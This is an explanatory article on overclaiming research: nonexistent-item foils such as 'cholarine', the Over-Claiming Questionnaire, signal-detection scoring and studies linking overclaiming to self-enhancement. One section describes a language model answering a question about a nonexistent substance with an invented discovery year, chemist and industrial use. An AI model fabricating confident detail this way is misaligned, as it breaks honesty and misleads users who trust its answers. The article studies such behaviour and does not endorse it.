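# Measuring AI overclaiming with items that do not exist

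## What is a nonexistent-item foil, and where did the idea come from?

A nonexistent-item foil is an invented name or term that a researcher places among real ones to detect false claims of knowledge. For example, on the Over-Claiming Questionnaire (OCQ), people rate how familiar they are with persons, events, works and terms, and the physical sciences page includes "cholarine" alongside real terms such as asteroid, photon and nuclear fusion. The word resembles "chlorine" but refers to nothing, so a person who reports knowing it well has made a false claim. Psychologists and survey researchers have used such items since the middle of the twentieth century, and some researchers now use them to test AI language models.

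Invented items let researchers detect overclaiming without testing what people know. Suppose a student rates their familiarity with hydroponics, the growing of plants without soil, as 5 on a scale that runs to 6. The student may be a keen gardener or may have half-heard the word once, and a researcher can't tell which from the rating alone. To find out, the researcher would have to write questions about hydroponics, mark the answers, and decide how much knowledge justifies a 5. Cholarine doesn't exist, so there is nothing to know about it, and any rating above zero is too high, whoever gives it.

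The genuine entries on such a list are its real items. Overclaiming, in the broad sense, means claiming to know something one does not or cannot know, whatever the cause. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, use the word more narrowly, for the tendency to claim knowledge of nonexistent items. They expect the same people to exaggerate on real items, so the student who gave hydroponics a 5 may be overclaiming too. A researcher can detect overclaiming without a further test only on the foils.

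The argument holds only if the item does not exist and the respondent has read it correctly. Paulhus and colleagues concede that the second condition can fail. Some people may mistake cholarine for a misprint of chlorine, and so claim to know a nonexistent item because they correctly remember a real one. This problem is hard to avoid because a foil has to resemble the real items. "Ultra-lipid", on the same page of the OCQ, adds a prefix to the chemical term for fats and related substances. "Plates of parallax" combines plate tectonics, a real item a few entries away, with parallax, the apparent shift of an object when the observer moves. Someone who has never heard of chlorine has no reason to find cholarine familiar, so people with a little knowledge may well claim to recognize a foil more often than people with none.

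### From consumer surveys to the Over-Claiming Questionnaire

The term overclaiming came out of a problem in survey research. People who admire a behaviour tend to report doing it more. They may be shading their answers to look good, which researchers call social desirability bias, or they may really do it more often. Researchers cannot tell which from a survey about real behaviour unless someone also observes the respondents.

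For a 1972 article on social desirability in surveys, Phillips and Clancy asked people about new products, books, television programmes and films, none of which existed. They also asked how desirable it was to be the sort of person who used such things. Randall and Fernandes report in *The Social Desirability Response Bias in Ethics Research* (2013, reprinted from 1991) that respondents who thought it highly desirable were more than twice as likely to claim to have used the items as those who thought it highly undesirable. Since nobody could have used any of them, accurate reporting could not explain the gap.

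In the two later accounts of this study, Randall and Fernandes describe questions about use, while Paulhus and colleagues describe ratings of familiarity. The difference matters because a made-up film title can feel vaguely familiar when it resembles many real ones, and a person may say so in good faith. Honest confusion less easily explains a claim to have watched the film, because that is a claim about the person's own past.

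Randall and Fernandes used the same kind of check for a more sensitive subject. They asked 348 students in a management course whether they had committed any of ten unethical acts, such as plagiarising a term paper or exchanging answers during an exam. The same survey listed five each of films, products, albums, television programmes and designer labels. Ten of these 25 items were invented, including a film, *Katherine's Mistake*, and an album, *Offender After Dark*. Students rated each item from 1 (not at all familiar) to 5 (very familiar). The researchers added up the ratings of the ten foils only, so scores could range from 10, meaning no false claims, to 50, meaning the student rated every foil very familiar. The average was 13.5. Thirty per cent of the students claimed none of the foils, and with an average that low, most of the others can have claimed only a little familiarity.

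Students who take pride in knowing about films might be more likely to claim they know one that doesn't exist, so they also tried a score that divided the ratings of the foils in each topic by the ratings of everything in that topic. The results were so close to the plain sum that they went back to the sum. Still, the attempt shows they saw that counting foils alone leaves out how much a person claims in general.

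Stanovich and Cunningham, who were studying the effects of reading, used foils differently in 1992. They gave people a list of names, half of them foils, and asked which authors they knew. They scored each person by subtracting the percentage of foils claimed from the percentage of real authors claimed. Someone who claimed 70 per cent of the authors and 10 per cent of the foils would score 60, and someone who claimed every name would score zero. They were not interested in overclaiming itself, but used the foils to remove the error it caused in their measure of knowledge.

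Paulhus and Bruce had already built an instrument for both purposes and presented it at a Canadian psychology conference in 1990. *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) describes its construction. Paulhus and Bruce drew items from the appendix to *Cultural Literacy*, where E. D. Hirsch listed some 4,600 things that he thought an educated American should recognise and be able to place. They sorted these items into eight categories: physical sciences, biology, social sciences and law, literary works, authors and literary characters, history, language, and fine arts. They then added two more categories, twentieth-century culture and consumer products. Each of the ten categories has 12 real items and 3 foils chosen to look plausible to a non-expert, so the whole questionnaire, the OCQ-150, has 120 real items and 30 foils. Respondents rate their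 familiarity with each entry from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well), and any rating above 0 for a foil counts as overclaiming. When Paulhus and Harms gave the OCQ-150 to a class with no time limit, everyone finished within 15 minutes.

The OCQ differs from the earlier lists mainly in mixing real and invented items. Phillips and Clancy used only invented items, while one in five OCQ items is a foil. If two people each claim six of the 30 foils, but one also claims 115 of the 120 real items and the other claims 20, counting foils alone gives them the same score. Because the OCQ includes both kinds of item, researchers can apply signal detection theory, a body of statistics for judging how people tell a signal from noise, to calculate one score for telling real items from invented ones and another for readiness to claim.

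Paulhus and colleagues wanted a more practical way to measure self-enhancement, the habit of describing oneself too favourably. Psychologists had long tried to measure it, but each method had a defect. Some asked people whether they ever swear, but a person who says no may be lying or may simply not swear. Others asked people to compare themselves with the average person, but some people are above average. The most convincing method compared a person's self-rating with an outside standard, such as a measured IQ or the judgement of people who knew them, but collecting that standard took considerable work. A foil needs no separately collected standard, because the correct rating is always zero. Researchers dispute whether the resulting score measures self-enhancement.

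Other lists followed. The Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* page mentions versions on fashion, sports and television, and describes a five-point scale in place of the original seven-point one. In *Reducing Overclaiming in Needs Assessments*, Jones, Calsyn and colleagues used fictitious agencies in a survey of which agencies people had heard of. A planner who wants to know whether the public has heard of a service needs some idea of how many people would say yes to any name.

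### Invented words and invented laws

Vocabulary testers used nonexistent words as foils well before the technique had a name. Miller and Swineford (1952), in *Effects of Directions Regarding Guessing on Item Statistics*, gave 801 first-year students at Annapolis a multiple-choice test of 100 words. Eighty were of ordinary difficulty, ten were extremely difficult, and ten did not exist. The testers told one third of the students nothing about guessing, warned one third against it, and encouraged one third to guess. The warning had the most direct effect on how many questions students attempted, while students told nothing behaved much like those encouraged to guess. The tendency to guess had almost no relation to ability.

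Their most interesting result is that the students responded to the difficult words in exactly the same way as to the nonsense ones. Evidently, very rare words and invented ones seem much alike to students. They differ for the researcher, because a student who picks a meaning for a very rare word might have met it before, but can't have met an invented one.

A year later, Ricciuti (1953), in *The Development of a Behavioral Measure of the Tendency to Overstate*, developed an experimental technique to measure how readily adults admitted ignorance when their pride was at stake, which seemed to vary widely. Ricciuti hoped that people who overstate their knowledge might also distort their answers to personality questionnaires, so that measuring overstatement could help identify them. Randall and Fernandes had much the same hope some forty years later.

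Invented words also appear in yes/no vocabulary tests, which are common in language teaching. Learners go down a list and mark the words they know. The list includes nonwords, strings that could be words of the language but are not, and the tester lowers the score of a learner who marks them. Testers still disagree about how large that correction should be. In *Exploiting psycholinguistic predictors to develop the vocabulary overclaiming in English (VOCE) measure*, Dubois combined this approach with the OCQ's to make an overclaiming test from English vocabulary, partly because the usual overclaiming items are volatile and unstandardised, which makes the role of the foils hard to study.

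Pollsters had a different reason for using foils. They worried that people give opinions on public questions they have never thought about, and asking about an invented law was a way to detect this. In 1980 Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about a "public affairs act" that did not exist. About a third offered an opinion. The share fell to roughly one in ten when the interviewer first gave people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion.

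People's answers about invented or very obscure laws varied with their party and their confidence in the government, which is evidence against the explanation that they answer at random to get past an awkward question. Many respondents seem to work out what the law is probably about and then give a sincere opinion on that. Bishop and colleagues also found, in a 1986 study that Randall and Fernandes discuss, that people who knew more about a subject were less likely to make this mistake.

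Unlike the OCQ, the poll question doesn't ask people whether they have heard of the item. It asks for their opinion of the act as if it existed, so anyone who gives one claims knowledge of the act only by implication. Respondents might reasonably trust an interviewer not to make up laws, so an opinion on a fictitious act is weaker evidence of overclaiming than a familiarity rating of 6 for cholarine.

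### Overconfidence, lying and fabrication

Overconfidence is one of several faults that are easily confused with overclaiming. Paulhus and colleagues define it as the tendency to overestimate the probability that one's answer is correct. A quiz contestant who is 90 per cent sure of each of twenty capital cities, and gets twelve right, is overconfident. All twenty countries exist, and the error can be detected only by marking the answers. Overclaiming can occur with hardly any confidence. A person who writes 1 beside cholarine, the weakest claim the scale allows, has still claimed some familiarity with something that does not exist.

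A foil shows that a claim of familiarity is false, but not whether the person believed it. A job applicant who has never heard of ultra-lipids and writes 6 to impress an employer is lying. A student who gives a similar rating because they sincerely believe the word came up in a biology lecture has overclaimed without lying. Randall and Fernandes therefore went too far when they called their scale "a direct and unambiguous measure of an individual's attempt to deceive". They themselves distinguish self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering account, from deliberately presenting a false front, and they end by asking for research into whether overclaiming is conscious.

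Fabrication means giving invented information about an item, and many papers on AI call it hallucination. A respondent who writes 5 beside ultra-lipid has given no information about ultra-lipids, but would be fabricating if they then explained that ultra-lipids store energy in the muscles of birds. People can also fabricate information about real items, such as the date of a real battle. The OCQ collects only numbers, so it records overclaiming but gives people no opportunity to fabricate.

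### Invented terms and language models

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. If a user asks when chemists discovered cholarine, the model may give a year, a chemist and an industrial use, in the even tone of an encyclopaedia. Writing about real substances provides a pattern for such an answer, and the model can complete the pattern whether or not the substance exists. Because cholarine does not exist, the researcher can call the claim false without looking anything up, as with the student's 5. Unlike the student, though, a model that overclaims usually fabricates too, because it answers in sentences and has to fill them with something. The alternative is abstention, which means not answering as though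 the item existed. A model abstains if it replies that it knows of no substance called cholarine, or asks whether the user meant chlorine.

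## How does signal detection separate knowledge from readiness to claim it?

Signal detection theory grew out of experiments in which people reported whether a faint signal, such as a tone in noise, was present. As on the OCQ, an answer could be right in two ways or wrong in two ways. On the OCQ, claiming a real item is a hit and denying it is a miss. Claiming a foil is a false alarm and denying it is a correct rejection. Researchers need only two of the four rates, because a person who claims 44 per cent of the real items must have missed the other 56 per cent. They normally use the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F.

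Neither rate by itself measures knowledge or readiness to claim it. A student who decides to say yes to anything that seems familiar will raise both rates, but learning more science will also raise the hit rate without making the student any readier to claim knowledge. To estimate knowledge and readiness separately, researchers therefore need a model of how they combine to produce the two rates.

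### Familiarity and the threshold

In the model, every item on the list feels familiar to the respondent to some degree. Photon may feel very familiar to a student, and hydroponics and cholarine only slightly. If a researcher could plot these feelings, the real items would form one distribution and the foils another. The real items would have the higher average, since the student has met some of them, but the distributions would overlap, because some foils feel more familiar than some real items.

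The student has only the feeling to go on, and must decide how strong it has to be before they say they know an item. That level is the threshold, or criterion. It reflects the student's readiness to claim, while their knowledge determines how far apart the two distributions lie. If a cautious student and a bold one have equal knowledge, their distributions are the same, but the bold student has a lower threshold and so claims to know more real items and more foils.

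Nobody can observe the feelings directly, so researchers assume that both distributions are normal, or bell-shaped. As *Signal Detection Theory* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, Gauss developed these ideas to handle errors in physical measurement, and they later let psychologists express the difference between two hidden signals in standardised units. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average.

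### Working out d′ and c

The calculation needs a function, z, that turns a share into a distance. On a normal curve half of the values lie below the average, and about 84 per cent lie below a point one standard deviation above it. So z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. Shares under a half give negative values, and z(.16) is about −1. Accuracy and the criterion are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

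In the first study of their 2003 paper, Paulhus and colleagues scored the OCQ answers of 137 psychology students. With any rating above 0 counted as a claim, the students claimed on average 44 per cent of the real items and 25 per cent of the foils. Since z(.44) is −0.15 and z(.25) is −0.67:

d′ = −0.15 + 0.67 = 0.52

c = −½(−0.15 − 0.67) = 0.41

Both numbers are distances in the model. If 25 per cent of the foils feel familiar enough to claim, the threshold must be 0.67 standard deviations above the foils' average. If 44 per cent of the real items do, it must be 0.15 standard deviations above the real items' average. The distance between the two averages, d′, is therefore 0.52. The midpoint between them is 0.26 above the foils' average, so the threshold's distance above that midpoint, c, is 0.41. A respondent whose c is zero misses real items as often as they claim foils. These students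 missed 56 per cent of the real items and claimed 25 per cent of the foils, so they were on the cautious side.

The values 0.52 and 0.41 are only an illustration, because they are calculated from group average rates, whereas Paulhus and colleagues scored each student separately. Averaging the rates first gives a different result from averaging the scores. If one student claims 5 per cent of the foils and another claims 45 per cent, their average rate is 25 per cent, which gives a z value of −0.67, but the average of their two z values is −0.89.

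A high c means caution, but readers of research on overclaiming expect a high score to mean more overclaiming. Paulhus and colleagues therefore reverse the sign and call the result bias, so a c of 0.41 becomes a bias of −0.41. The sign is easy to reverse twice by accident. *A Brief Guide to Scoring an Overclaiming Questionnaire* has a footnote about multiplying c by −1, but its printed formula, [z(H) + z(F)]/2, already omits c's minus sign. Anyone who followed both would score the most eager claimers as the most cautious.

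Readers also have to check which score a study uses for overclaiming. *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence* describes a questionnaire that mixes invented episodes such as "The Journey of Aruk" with real ones such as Cain and Abel, and uses d′ as the index. A person who claims to know 10 per cent of both the real and the invented episodes would have a d′ of zero, as would a person who claims 90 per cent of both, but their bias scores would be −1.28 and 1.28.

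A high bias score may mean that someone claims items on weak evidence, or that items feel more familiar to them to begin with. Suppose two students have the same threshold, but everything on the list, real or invented, feels more familiar to one of them. That student will claim more real items and more foils. A lower threshold would produce the same rates, so no calculation from H and F can tell the two cases apart.

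### Six cutoffs from one set of ratings

The formulas need yes-or-no answers, but OCQ respondents give ratings from 0 to 6. Paulhus and colleagues convert the ratings using six cutoffs, from 1 to 6, and count any rating at or above the cutoff as a claim. At each cutoff, they calculate d′ and c from the person's hit and false-alarm rates. They then average the six d′ values and the six c values to get the person's final scores.

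Suppose a student rates 20 of the 30 foils at 0, six at 1, three at 2 and one at 4. The false-alarm rate is .33 at the lowest cutoff, .13 at the next, and .03 at the two after that. It is zero at the top two cutoffs, and a rate of zero has no finite z, so scorers have to adjust such rates before using the formulas.

Averaging makes bias depend on how strongly people claim items as well as on how many they claim. If two students claim the same ten foils, but one writes 1 beside each and the other writes 6, they have the same false-alarm rate at the lowest cutoff and different rates at the other five. The student who wrote 6 therefore gets a much higher bias score. That seems right, since a 6 for cholarine is a bolder claim than a 1. But a student who rarely uses the top of any rating scale will also get a lower score, and that habit may have little to do with overclaiming.

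The procedure varies slightly between studies. Paulhus and Harms standardised the scores from each cutoff before averaging them, so that a cutoff with widely spread scores would not dominate the result. The studies behind the *Brief Guide* used ratings of 0, 1 and 2, so they had only two cutoffs to average.

A researcher can also plot the six pairs of rates as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. Someone who cannot tell real items from foils claims both at the same rate, so their points fall on the diagonal. The better a person tells the two apart, the further their curve bows above the diagonal.

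All the points on one curve have the same accuracy but different thresholds. If d′ is 0.52, a person who claims 5 per cent of the foils should claim about 13 per cent of the real items. Someone who claims 25 per cent of the foils should claim about 44 per cent of the real items, and someone who claims 50 per cent should claim about 70 per cent.

### Why a better-informed person can look more biased

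A student who claims 80 per cent of the real items and 25 per cent of the foils has a d′ of about 1.5, compared with 0.52 for the average student in the example, correctly reflecting the student's greater knowledge. But c falls from 0.41 to about −0.08, so the bias score rises from −0.41 to 0.08. The better-informed student therefore looks more biased, even though both students claim the same share of foils.

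The threshold is still 0.67 above the foils' average. The midpoint between the averages for the real items and the foils has risen from 0.26 to 0.76 above the foils' average, because the real items now feel much more familiar. The threshold, which used to lie above the midpoint, is now just below it.

To get the same bias score as the average student, the better-informed one would have to claim only about 5 per cent of the foils. Using c as the index therefore means expecting people who know more to reject more foils. That is reasonable for some subjects, since someone who can name every work by an author will probably notice an invented title. It is less reasonable for foils like cholarine, where a little knowledge can mislead.

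The correlation between accuracy and bias in a sample depends on how people differ. A higher hit rate raises both scores, so they tend to rise together if people differ mainly in how many real items they claim. A higher false-alarm rate raises bias but lowers accuracy, so the scores tend to move in opposite directions if people differ mainly in how many foils they claim. At a single cutoff, the correlation is zero only when z(H) and z(F) vary equally from person to person. Paulhus and colleagues report a correlation of .21 in their first study, while Paulhus and Harms report −.26 in theirs. Both correlations are small, but they show that accuracy and bias can still be related when they are scored separately.

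### Other ways to score the same answers

Several other indexes use the same two rates. The table compares them for the average student and the better-informed one, only at the lowest cutoff.

| Index | Formula | H = .44, F = .25 | H = .80, F = .25 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy, d′ | z(H) − z(F) | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| Simple subtraction | H − F | .19 | .55 |
| Correction for guessing | (H − F)/(1 − F) | .25 | .73 |
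| Bias, or c reversed | ½[z(H) + z(F)] | −0.41 | 0.08 |
| Yes rate | H + F | .69 | 1.05 |
| False-alarm rate | F | .25 | .25 |
| Threshold above the foils' average | −z(F) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Beta | exp(c × d′) | 1.24 | 0.88 |

Paulhus and colleagues prefer c to the false-alarm rate as a measure of overclaiming, although they accept that the false-alarm rate is the most convincing measure on its face. One reason is that scoring only the foils discards any evidence of exaggeration on the real items. They also found that the false-alarm rate often rises with the hit rate, so it mixes overclaiming with accurate reports of knowledge.

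Researchers still score foils alone. In *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021) asked 168 people about 13 real mathematical terms and three invented ones, such as "declarative fraction". They used the average rating of the invented terms as the overclaiming score, which correlated .31 with the average rating of the real terms. A general readiness to claim knowledge would produce that correlation, which supports using both kinds of item. The correlation would also arise if people who know some mathematics tend to find "declarative fraction" familiar, in which case c has the same problem as the false-alarm rate.

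The last example suggests a reason to use −z(F), which measures the threshold from the foils' average instead of from the midpoint. It does not change when a person knows more real items, so the two students in the table get the same value. However, it contains no information beyond the false-alarm rate, and at any one cutoff it ranks people in the reverse order of F. The notation can also mislead, because *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*, a study of birds that hide food, uses the letter c for this distance from the lower average.

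Beta is the most popular bias index in signal detection work. It compares the heights of the curves for real items and foils at the threshold, so a beta of 2 means that a feeling of that strength is twice as common among real items as among foils. Paulhus and colleagues reject it because it moves towards its neutral value of 1 as accuracy falls. If a person cannot tell real items from foils at all, the two curves coincide and beta is 1 wherever the threshold lies. Someone who claims 90 per cent of all items would then appear as unbiased as someone who claims 10 per cent. This makes beta unsuitable for measuring overclaiming, because the index has to work for people who know little about the subject.

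The simplest alternative measure of accuracy is H minus F, which Stanovich and Cunningham used with their author lists. Paulhus and Harms tried it alongside d′ and used the yes rate as a simple measure of bias, calling the two the common-sense scores. The common-sense accuracy score was as consistent across items as d′, with reliabilities of .90 and .89. The yes rate was slightly less consistent than c, at .79 against .84. In *BRAND*, a database on how well people recognise brands and logos, H minus F and d′ correlated .98 for brands and .97 for logos. The choice between them will often make little difference when ranking respondents or items within one study.

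Vocabulary testers sometimes also divide the difference by 1 − F. *Disease vocabulary size as a surrogate marker for physicians' disease knowledge volume*, which concerns a test with invented diseases, credits this method to Meara and Buxton. The method assumes that a person claims every word they know and guesses at the rest, saying yes to unknown words as often as to invented ones. If they know a share k of the real words, the hit rate is H = k + (1 − k)F, so k = (H − F)/(1 − F). By this formula, the average OCQ student knew 25 per cent of the real items, having claimed 44 per cent.

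If researchers skip the cutoffs and compare the average rating of real items with that of foils, the difference depends partly on where people place the boundaries between ratings. Higham found this when examining the method in research on misinformation. Two groups could be equally good at telling real items from invented ones and still differ on this measure because they use the scale differently.

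### What the formulas take for granted

Anyone who calculates d′ and c assumes that familiarity comes in degrees and is normally distributed. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* describes a rival family of threshold models, in which a person either remembers an item or guesses. Here "threshold" refers to memory, not to the level at which someone decides to claim an item. Simple subtraction fits this view and implies that ROC curves are straight lines.

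If normal curves describe the data better, subtraction scores cautious people too low. Of two people with a d′ of 0.52, one who claims 25 per cent of the foils scores .19 by subtraction, while one who claims 5 per cent scores only about .08. If threshold models describe the data better, d′ will change with caution even when accuracy stays the same.

The formulas also require the two curves to be equally wide. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, argue that requiring equal width is indefensible in research on recognition memory, where people study a list and later pick out its items from among new ones. The curve for studied items is typically about 25 per cent wider than the curve for new ones.

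Suppose the same holds on an overclaiming test, and that the average real item is above the average foil by one standard deviation of the foils. A bold student who claims half the foils would then claim 79 per cent of the real items and get a d′ of 0.80. A cautious student with identical knowledge, who claims 7 per cent of the foils and 34 per cent of the real items, would get about 1.1 and so look more knowledgeable.

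Levi and colleagues simulated pairs of conditions that differed in readiness to claim but had the same true accuracy, and counted how often a statistical test wrongly found a difference in accuracy. This should happen 5 per cent of the time, but both subtraction and d′ exceeded that rate in many cases. Larger studies do not help, because the error is systematic. In earlier simulations by Rotello and colleagues, the rate of false findings rose as high as 100 per cent as the number of participants and trials grew.

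Levi and colleagues recommend a less common index, dₐ, which allows for unequal spread:

dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the foils divided by the spread of the real items, or 0.8 in the example. The bold student and the cautious one both get a dₐ of 0.88. If the spreads are equal, s is 1 and dₐ equals d′. A researcher can estimate s by plotting z(H) against z(F) at several cutoffs and measuring the slope of the line. The OCQ already provides six cutoffs. Averaging the six d′ values does not solve the problem, because a cautious person's thresholds may be higher at all six.

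Higham recommends another measure, the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the shape of the distributions. Levi and colleagues found that this also mixed accuracy with bias in many of their simulations. Researchers have only a few points on the curve and join them with straight lines, which cuts off some of the area. The amount cut off depends on where the person's thresholds fall.

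The figure of 25 per cent may not hold for the OCQ, which is a reason to estimate s from the ratings. In a memory experiment everyone has just studied the same list, while OCQ respondents met the real items at school, in books or in conversation, if at all. Almost everyone knows asteroid and far fewer know hydroponics, so the spread of the real items could well be wider in the OCQ.

The formulas also treat the items of each kind as interchangeable, but in practice d′ describes a person's performance on one particular list. If a researcher replaces obvious foils with ones that closely resemble real terms, false-alarm rates will rise and accuracy will fall, even though nobody knows less. The threshold may also appear to have moved. Two groups who answered different lists are therefore hard to compare. Even on one list, a foil may tempt chemists more than historians, so two people with equal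 bias scores may have claimed quite different items.

### Modelling each item

Item response theory deals with this by estimating the properties of every item along with those of every person. *Face identification proficiency test designed using item response theory* gives a common version for questions that have a right answer. The probability that a person answers correctly depends on their ability, θ, and on three properties of the item:

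P = g + (1 − g) × L[a(θ − b)]

L is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The number g is the chance that someone with very little ability guesses the right answer. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the curve is steepest, where the probability of a correct answer is halfway between g and 1. The discrimination, a, is high if a small difference in ability makes a large difference to that probability.

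With a single ability, this formula could not separate knowledge from readiness to claim. Jin, Paulhus and Shih (2023), in *A New Approach to Desirable Responding*, developed a multidimensional model for overclaiming data, which describes each person by more than one number. In a simulation, the model and signal detection gave comparable measures of accuracy and bias. They then applied the model to two sets of real answers, one about mathematical terms and the other about Chinese idioms, to show how it can help researchers compare groups and choose items.

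The agreement in the simulation is reassuring for anyone who already has d′ and c scores. The new model's advantage is that it also gives estimates for each item. A researcher can't tell from a d′ of 0.52 whether a respondent's false alarms came from all 30 foils or from a few that almost everybody claims. With the item estimates, the researcher can find those few and replace them before giving the test again.

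## Does an overclaiming score measure self-enhancement?

A bias score measures how readily a person claims to know things, but not why. Paulhus and colleagues interpret it as a measure of self-enhancement. A person could also score high because their memory makes most names feel familiar, or because they filled in the questionnaire without reading it. Psychologists therefore look for construct validity, which is evidence that a score measures what its name suggests. They usually check whether people with high scores also score high on other measures of the same quality, and whether the score is unrelated to qualities it isn't meant to measure.

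### The discussion-group study

The 137 psychology students who claimed 44 per cent of the real items and 25 per cent of the foils were taking part in a wider study of how people see themselves and how others see them. Paulhus and colleagues divided them into 30 groups of four or five strangers, who met for 20 minutes a week over seven weeks. The groups talked about their families' personalities, their worries and their own good and bad qualities, and one week they discussed verbal and numerical problems. After the last meeting, each student rated themselves and the rest of their group on 25 qualities. Five of these concerned mental ability, and another five concerned observable self-enhancement, such as "brags a lot" and "is egotistical".

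The students had completed several questionnaires before the groups met. One measured non-clinical narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance. It has 40 pairs of statements, such as "I would make a great leader" and "I am just an average person", and people choose one from each pair. A second scale measured exaggerations that people honestly believe (self-deceptive enhancement), and a third measured the front that people put on for others (impression management). The students also took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute IQ test.

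Two more measures compared the students' self-ratings with an outside standard. For intelligence, the researchers took the part of each self-rating that the IQ score did not predict, so a student who rated themselves much higher than others with the same IQ scored high on exaggeration. For personality, they did the same using ratings from the rest of the group instead of IQ scores. This measure mainly reflected exaggerated claims to be outgoing and open to new ideas.

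The researchers then used accuracy and bias together to predict each measure. The results are standardised regression coefficients (β). A β of .35 for bias means that if two students have equal accuracy and one is a standard deviation higher in bias, that student's predicted score on the measure is .35 of a standard deviation higher.

| Measure | β for accuracy | β for bias |
|---|---:|---:|
| IQ test | .52 | .17 |
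| Narcissism | −.15 | .35 |
| Self-deceptive enhancement | .11 | .30 |
| Impression management | −.15 | −.15 |
| Self-rated ability, relative to IQ | .13 | .25 |
| Self-rated personality, relative to group's ratings | .03 | .22 |

Bias also predicted the ratings of bragging and egotism (β = .35). This is perhaps the most persuasive result, because it does not rely on what the students wrote about themselves. Bias also did at least as well as the two discrepancy measures it might replace. For example, its β for narcissism was .35, compared with .31 for exaggerated intelligence and .17 for exaggerated personality, although the differences were not statistically significant. The 15-minute questionnaire therefore gave roughly the same information as measures that required an IQ test or seven weeks of meetings.

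The relationships are moderate, and the small sample leaves their size quite uncertain. If the β of .35 is treated as a correlation, bias accounts for about 12 per cent of the variance in students' narcissism, and the true correlation could plausibly be from .19 to .49.

The subtitle of the 2003 paper describes the technique as measuring self-enhancement "independent of ability", but the results are less clear. Among students of equal accuracy, the β between bias and IQ was .17, which is small but statistically significant. Accuracy and bias correlated at .21 in this sample, so the simple correlation between bias and IQ must have been about .28 (.17 + .52 × .21). In the data that Paulhus and Harms reported a year later, accuracy and bias correlated at −.26, and the simple correlation between bias and the same IQ test was only .04. Whether cleverer people seem to overclaim more therefore depends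 on how accuracy and bias are related in the sample.

### Consistency and knowledge

A measure of a lasting trait should give similar scores over time. In a pilot study, Paulhus and Bruce gave 44 students the questionnaire twice, eight weeks apart. The two sets of scores correlated at .76 for accuracy and .80 for bias, which is reasonably stable. Students who overclaimed in one of the ten categories, such as science or art, also tended to overclaim in the others.

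Some people prefer the high end of any rating scale. To check for this, Paulhus and Bruce reversed the scale in one category. Bias in that category was still related to bias in the other nine, which a habit of writing high numbers would not explain.

The evidence is stronger for accuracy as a measure of knowledge. Besides the Wonderlic, Paulhus and Harms gave students a 100-item vocabulary test. Accuracy predicted vocabulary scores with a β of .54 or .59, depending on the scoring method. It was also more closely related to the verbal items on the Wonderlic (.60) than to the nonverbal ones (.32), as one would expect if accuracy measures what people have learned. For comparison, college students' ratings of their own intelligence rarely correlate above .25 with their test scores.

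Students in the pilot study also rated how knowledgeable they thought they were. Bias predicted this rating (β = .47), but accuracy was not a significant predictor (β = .23). Students who thought they knew a lot tended to be those who claimed many items, whether or not they could tell real items from invented ones. This fits self-enhancement, but the evidence is weak because there were only 44 students and because rating one's general knowledge is very similar to rating one's familiarity with 150 items.

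### Later tests of self-enhancement

If overclaiming is a form of self-enhancement, people who overclaim should also describe themselves more favourably than the facts warrant. Ludeke and Makransky (2016), in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, tested this with 704 adults from the general community. They compared participants' descriptions of their personality with reports from peers, and descriptions of their ability with performance on a cognitive test. The bias scores were unrelated to either kind of exaggeration or to self-deceptive enhancement. One bias index had a modest relationship with narcissism.

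The difference from the student study is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true correlation with exaggerated personality were .22, about 95 per cent of samples of 704 people would give a value between .15 and .29. Either students who have spent seven weeks in discussion groups differ from adults in general, or the original figures were too high.

The connection with narcissism has also shrunk. Keller and colleagues cite an online study of more than 1,500 people that found a correlation of .12, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the differences between people. In their own study of mathematical terms, they looked for connections with the three "dark triad" traits, reasoning that each would suggest a different motive. Narcissists might overclaim to feel good about themselves. People high in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, might do it because they expect to gain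 from seeming competent. People high in psychopathy might do it on impulse.

None of the three traits predicted overclaiming. Together with self-esteem, they explained less than 1 per cent of the differences between participants.

Keller and colleagues also expected people who overclaim to take more risks, since anyone who claims to know a term might have to explain it. They asked participants how willing they were to take risks and then gave them three tasks with money at stake. In one, they pumped up balloons on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing the money if the balloon burst. In another, they could invest up to €1.50 in a project that had an even chance of paying back two and a half times the investment or nothing. In the third, they decided how much of €10 to entrust to a stranger, knowing the sum would triple and the stranger would decide how much to return. The correlations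 with overclaiming ranged from −.08 to .12, and none was significant.

These results count against a strong connection but not a weak one, because a sample of 168 can reliably detect only correlations of about .21 or more and would often miss one of .12. The narcissism questionnaire was short and did not separate different kinds of narcissism, and the overclaiming score came from only three foils. Participants had nothing to lose by claiming to know "declarative fraction", so overclaiming may not have felt risky.

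Overclaiming did correlate at .30 with people's confidence that they could solve ten mathematical problems, such as finding the square root of 529 by hand. Keller and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the confidence was unjustified, but they did not test anyone's mathematics, so they could not check how much of each person's confidence was justified. They also suggest that a feeling of expertise, accurate or not, might produce both the confidence and the overclaiming. In that case, people would overclaim because they misjudge what they know, whether or not they want to look good.

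Results from other studies are also mixed. Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019), in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, list several studies that link overclaiming in ordinary research settings to narcissism, self-deceptive enhancement or overconfidence, and several that do not reproduce these links. Paulhus co-authored both of the studies they cite for overconfidence. Goecke and colleagues (2020) compared four rival accounts of overclaiming and found little or no overlap with self-enhancement.

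Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Dunlop and colleagues point out that some researchers use c and others use the false-alarm rate or something derived from it. A study that finds a connection with narcissism using one index is therefore not quite a replication of a study that used the other.

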